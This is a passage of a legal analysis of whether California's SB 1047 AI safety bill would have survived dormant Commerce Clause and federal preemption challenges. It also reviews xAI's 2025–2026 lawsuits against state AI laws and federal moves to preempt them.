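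A challenger would then have had to show that even this local benefit was small. Perault and Ramaswamy claim that the RAISE Act only imposes procedures and that none of its provisions strengthens protection against unsafe AI. Yet they report in the same article that it requires safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm and could block a release. SB 1047 had comparable provisions. It was uncertain whether these would have prevented a disaster, but a judge would have been reluctant to call them worthless before anyone had tried them.

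The votes in *Ross* also suggest that a challenge to the bill would have been hard to win at the Supreme Court, where the same nine justices were sitting in 2024. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett would probably have declined to weigh the bill's economic burden against the lives it might save. Sotomayor and Kagan would first have required a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The four partial dissenters were the most receptive, but they needed a fifth vote, and they had said only that the pork producers' claim should be reconsidered.

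### Four developers

The result would have depended on the developer. For a San Francisco lab that sells its model nationwide, an extraterritoriality claim would have been very weak, because California would have been regulating work done in California. *Sam Francis* would not have helped the lab much, because the law in that case applied to sales California residents made outside the state, while this lab would have planned, tested and released its model from San Francisco. The lab could still have argued that delays harmed customers in other states, but that is a Pike claim and would have faced all the difficulties described above.

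A Texas lab that sold access to Californians would have had a better case, but only against part of the bill. California could probably have required safeguards for the service the lab sold in the state, much as it can set standards for pork sold there. The ban on releasing a dangerous model would have been harder to defend if it had also stopped the lab from selling to Texans. A court could have solved this by limiting any injunction to California.

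The pre-training duties raise the closest question for this lab. California would have argued that Proposition 12 also determines how farmers in other states raise their pigs. The lab would have answered that Proposition 12 imposes nothing on a farmer until someone sells the pork in California, whereas SB 1047 required a protocol before training began. It could also have cited *Sharpsmart*, in which a real connection to California did not entitle the state to control what the company did in Kentucky. The state might have won by presenting the protocol as a condition of selling the model in California, but the bill did not say that.

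The challenge would have been strongest for a Texas lab that trained a model and kept it out of California. By enforcing the bill against this lab, California would have been regulating Texans' work in Texas with no sale to justify it. That resembles *Edgar* as Gorsuch described it. It also fits a concern in Chief Justice John Roberts's partial dissent, where he distinguished ordinary cross-border effects from a law that forces compliance on producers who do not want to sell in the state. California could have replied that a cyberattack using the model might still hurt Californians. Under *Healy*, such effects were not enough, and even if *Ross* weakened that principle, the lab would also have had a due process claim. A court would probably have avoided the issue by reading the bill not to cover this lab.

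An open-weight release is more complicated because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run or modify the model. Suppose a Texas lab posts its weights online and other companies use them to serve Californians. The lab could block downloads from California, but somebody in Nevada could download the weights and pass them on. Perault and Ramaswamy conclude that such a lab has no way to leave the state's market. Goldsmith and Volokh's argument supports California's case less here, because they assume a law that excuses companies that make reasonable efforts to keep forbidden material out, and SB 1047 contained no such excuse.

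The Minnesota drug case would also have helped the open-weight lab, because Minnesota had regulated a manufacturer's out-of-state sale on the ground that the product later reached a Minnesotan. California's best reply would have been that the lab chose to publish its weights and could have offered access through its own servers instead. *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), which Gorsuch relied on in *Ross*, held that the Commerce Clause does not protect a company's preferred method of operation. Perault and Ramaswamy answer that two presidential administrations have supported open-source AI. That support may be a good reason for Congress to protect open-source AI, but it does not create constitutional protection. The lab would have had a serious claim, particularly against a ban on release, though a weaker one than the lab that kept its model out of California.

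### Why the type of challenge matters

These differences would have made it hard to defeat the bill in a single lawsuit. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff attacks the law itself and ordinarily has to show that it has no valid applications, or at least very few. Applying the bill to the San Francisco lab would obviously have been valid, so a facial claim based on extraterritoriality would probably have failed. In an as-applied challenge, the court decides only whether the state may enforce the law against a particular party or conduct. The Texas lab with no California customers could have won that kind of case.

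The defendants in *Sam Francis* could challenge part of a California law on its face because the state had written a separate clause for sellers who lived there, and the court could remove that clause. SB 1047 had no separate clause for out-of-state developers. Its definition covered developers in Austin and San Francisco alike, so a court would have had to block particular applications of it, as the bill's severability clause allowed.

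Pike balancing offered the only realistic way to attack the whole bill, because it lets a court compare a law's total burden on interstate commerce with its total local benefit. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right to make it the main argument of its 2024 letter, but Pike is also the dormant Commerce Clause test that gives states the most leeway.

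## Did federal law preempt the bill, and have similar AI laws been challenged since?

Federal law almost certainly did not preempt SB 1047, because no federal statute in 2024 covered the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since the veto, Elon Musk's company xAI has sued three states over other AI laws. Only its suit against Colorado is known to include a dormant Commerce Clause claim, and no court is known to have ruled on that claim.

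### Federal law in 2024

Congress can expressly preempt state law by putting a preemption clause in a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. No federal statute had a similar clause about AI models.

Courts can infer field preemption without an express preemption clause if federal regulation is thorough or the federal interest is dominant. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety, where a federal agency licenses reactors under detailed rules, but it upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state had acted for economic reasons. No federal agency licensed AI models or set binding safety standards for training them.

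An opponent could have argued that national security and weapons of mass destruction are federal matters. Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out that building such weapons and carrying out large cyberattacks were federal crimes. But those statutes punish attackers and do not regulate how AI developers test their models. California's own criminal laws on both subjects also operated alongside the federal ones. Courts generally assume that federal law does not displace a state's traditional power to protect public safety unless Congress clearly intended it to.

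Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to Congress's goals. The closest thing to a federal rule on frontier models was President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defense. The order told the Commerce Department to require companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, security and safety test results. SB 1047 used the same computing threshold.

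A developer could have sent those reports to the federal government and also written a safety protocol for California. The order did not authorize anyone to release a model that a state considered too dangerous, and it did not bar states from requiring more. Federal officials' policy preferences do not create a conflict either. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement priorities of federal officers. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so even a successful preemption argument based on it might not have lasted.

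The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1047 would duplicate federal efforts. Duplication can be a good reason to veto a bill, but a state and the federal government may regulate the same danger unless Congress has decided otherwise.

### How the bill made room for federal law

The bill included provisions meant to avoid conflicts with federal law. The version the California Legislature sent to Newsom required developers to consider federal guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. It also let them use a model to comply with federal law before completing the steps required for its release.

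Under Section 22603(j), the bill's main safety duties did not apply to a product or service to the extent that they would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency. For example, if a Defense Department contract for a model barred the developer from showing certain test results to outsiders, the bill's requirement to give the developer's auditor unredacted material would not have applied to those results.

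The exception was narrow. A duty would not have strictly conflicted with a federal contract merely because it was expensive or inconvenient, and the exception did not cover the separate rules for computing clusters and whistleblowers. A developer with a federal contract would still have had to meet the duties when it sold the same model to the public, even if a federal agency had helped develop the model.

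Section 22609 was broader and made every duty in the chapter inapplicable where federal law preempted that duty. This added little, because the Supremacy Clause would have had the same effect. Its main use would have been to confirm that a conflict between federal law and one duty should not invalidate the others. It would also have covered later federal laws, so California would not have needed to amend the bill if Congress had regulated frontier models.

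Section 22609 would not have resolved Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional argument. A court could have found that no federal law preempted SB 1047 and still blocked its enforcement against a Texas lab under the dormant Commerce Clause.

### Wanting Congress to decide

Much of the debate about AI as a federal matter was about who *should* write the rules. OpenAI quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, in its call for federal rules. In a letter of August 7, Lofgren warned that companies might avoid California. That prediction was a reason to oppose the bill, not evidence that a federal law preempted it.

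Lofgren's position in Congress gave her warning political weight but no legal force. Congress can preempt state law by enacting a statute, but a letter from one member, or even a whole committee, cannot. Someone could therefore agree with Lofgren that California should not enact SB 1047 and still believe that the state had the power to do so.

### The moratorium vote

Congress considered blocking state AI laws in 2025. *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"*, a post by Vanderbilt law student Farlow, describes a proposed moratorium in that year's budget bill. It would have required states to stop enforcing most AI-specific laws, at first for ten years and in a later version for five. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and Trump signed the bill without it three days later.

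The vote left state AI laws in place, but it did not protect them from the dormant Commerce Clause. Congress can allow states to burden interstate commerce in ways the clause would otherwise forbid. After Congress passed a law in 1945 leaving insurance regulation and taxation to the states, the Supreme Court upheld a South Carolina tax that fell only on out-of-state insurers. But the Court requires Congress to make such permission unmistakably clear. Deleting a proposed ban does not meet that standard, because senators may have objected to its length, breadth or place in a budget bill.

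The Senate's 99 to 1 vote also does not suggest that state AI laws were invalid without congressional approval. A court reviewing SB 1047 would have asked the same questions about discrimination, reach and burden if the Senate had never voted.

Farlow agrees that the clause still applies, but is too confident about the result. He argues that state AI laws, "taken together", could create a patchwork that would stop AI development, and that courts would almost certainly find this burden clearly excessive. Under *Pike*, courts ordinarily weigh the burden of the law before them, not the combined burden of every state's laws. He also relies on *Healy*'s broad rule against regulating commerce in other states, but doesn't discuss *Ross*, which greatly narrowed it.

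### The 2025 executive order and the federal bills

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, quotes the order's complaint that state laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders, "impinging on interstate commerce". Trump directed federal agencies to consider withholding some discretionary funding from states whose AI laws conflicted with federal policy, and to recommend a uniform federal framework.

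He also ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the task force was to challenge state laws on Commerce Clause, preemption or other legal grounds. The order made an argument like Andreessen Horowitz's part of federal litigation policy. It did not make the argument correct, because a president cannot preempt state laws by declaring that they burden commerce.

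The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026, but had not released one by late April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that Colorado's was the only state AI law the order singled out.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission tried another approach. It proposed a policy statement warning that companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states might be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A policy statement describes how an agency reads the law and does not displace state law by itself. This one also had little to do with most of SB 1047's duties, which concerned testing, security and release.

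Only Congress could have settled the matter nationwide. In mid-2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the draft would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That phrase closely describes SB 1047's pre-training duties. If California had enacted SB 1047 and Congress had then passed the draft, express preemption would almost certainly have made those duties unenforceable for three years.

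Congress had not passed it by the fall. In October, Mills (2026) wrote in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that there was still no federal AI law. Bills that the current Congress does not pass will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027.

### Lawsuits over later state AI laws

xAI has brought the three main suits against state AI laws, each against the state's attorney general. None of the courts had decided a Commerce Clause claim at the latest stage reported.

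| Suit and law | Grounds xAI pleaded | Ruling | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xAI v. Bonta*: California's training-data disclosure law | Taking of property, free speech, vagueness | Preliminary injunction denied | Appeal pending, April 2026 |
| *xAI v. Weiser*: Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination | Free speech, Commerce Clause, vagueness, equal protection | No ruling on the merits | Case on hold, with new state rules pending in October 2026 |
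| *xAI v. Ellison*: Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" | Free speech | Preliminary injunction denied | Appeal filed, September 2026 |

The Colorado suit comes closest to the dispute over SB 1047. The state's 2024 law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against discrimination in areas like hiring, lending and housing. xAI argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on April 9, that the law applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, even if the resident was elsewhere and the developer had built the system in another state. xAI said this regulated conduct "entirely outside Colorado". It also claimed that the law failed Pike balancing because its burdens far outweighed any local benefit.

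Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* reports that xAI based its extraterritoriality claim on the "horizontal separation of powers" as well as the Commerce Clause. That phrase means that the states are equals and cannot govern each other's territory. It gives xAI another basis for the claim if a court decides that *Ross* removed the dormant Commerce Clause's separate limit on extraterritorial laws.

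The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24, but only to argue that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause. It objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Cooper and colleagues point out that its complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states. The department left out the Commerce Clause even though it had instructions to use it and xAI had already pleaded it in the case. This is only weak evidence that the department doubted the Commerce Clause claim, because it may have thought equal protection fit this law better.

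Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law while the case was on hold. On April 27, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended all deadlines until it ruled on an injunction request that xAI had yet to file. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the order also protected companies from penalties for violations up to 14 days after that ruling.

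Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, described this as the task force's first legal win. Jung works at TechFreedom, one of the groups that had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. The pause was a practical victory for xAI, but the state had agreed to it and the court had not found anything unconstitutional. The Justice Department's announcement also did not mention the task force.

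In May, Colorado's legislature passed SB 26-189, a narrower law on automated decisions, to replace the law in dispute, as Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reported. Colorado had repealed the original law by mid-July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general scheduled a hearing on its rules for October 26. The court's order also refers to replacement legislation, so xAI could still ask for an injunction against the new law.

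Even a ruling on the original Colorado law would have been an imperfect guide to SB 1047. Colorado's law protected Colorado residents, and xAI acknowledged that it counted as a developer because it did business in the state. SB 1047 was not limited to protecting Californians or to developers doing business in California. If a court had upheld Colorado's law because of its connections to the state, California could not have used the same reasoning against a Texas lab with no Californian customers. SB 1047 would have looked more vulnerable if the court had struck down Colorado's law as extraterritorial despite those connections.

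xAI would also have been in a different position under SB 1047. Its complaint emphasizes that it has no offices in Colorado, but it gives Palo Alto, California, as the company's principal place of business. California would mostly have been regulating xAI at home, which is where the extraterritoriality argument is weakest.

That may help explain why xAI did not use the Commerce Clause against California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak and was too vague. The trial court refused to block the law, and Cooper and colleagues reported in late April 2026 that xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit.

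The appeal could affect the free-speech objection that Chamber of Progress raised against SB 1047, since that bill also required developers to publish documents. It is less relevant to trade secrets, because SB 1047 let developers remove them from the published versions. The appeal cannot settle whether California may regulate training in Texas, because xAI did not raise that question.

The Minnesota case is even further from SB 1047. The state banned technology that generates realistic images of people's intimate parts that were not in the original picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks such cases, lists the First Amendment as xAI's only ground for challenging the law in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The Justice Department supported xAI, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). A judge still refused in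 September to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm.

xAI relied only on free speech, even though Minnesota is in the Eighth Circuit, whose ruling on generic drug prices is the most helpful recent precedent for an extraterritoriality claim. A ban on a particular kind of image is an obvious target for a free-speech claim, so xAI's choice is weak evidence of how it rated its chances under the Commerce Clause.

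The two laws most like SB 1047 are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, and no Commerce Clause suit against either is publicly known. A company might accept a law it considers unconstitutional because complying costs less than suing, and SB 53's transparency duties are much lighter than SB 1047's would have been. A challenge to SB 53 would still be the best available test of SB 1047's reach, because SB 53's definition of a developer also does not require a connection to California. It would be a poor test of Pike balancing, since SB 53 does not require an annual outside audit or forbid releasing a dangerous model.
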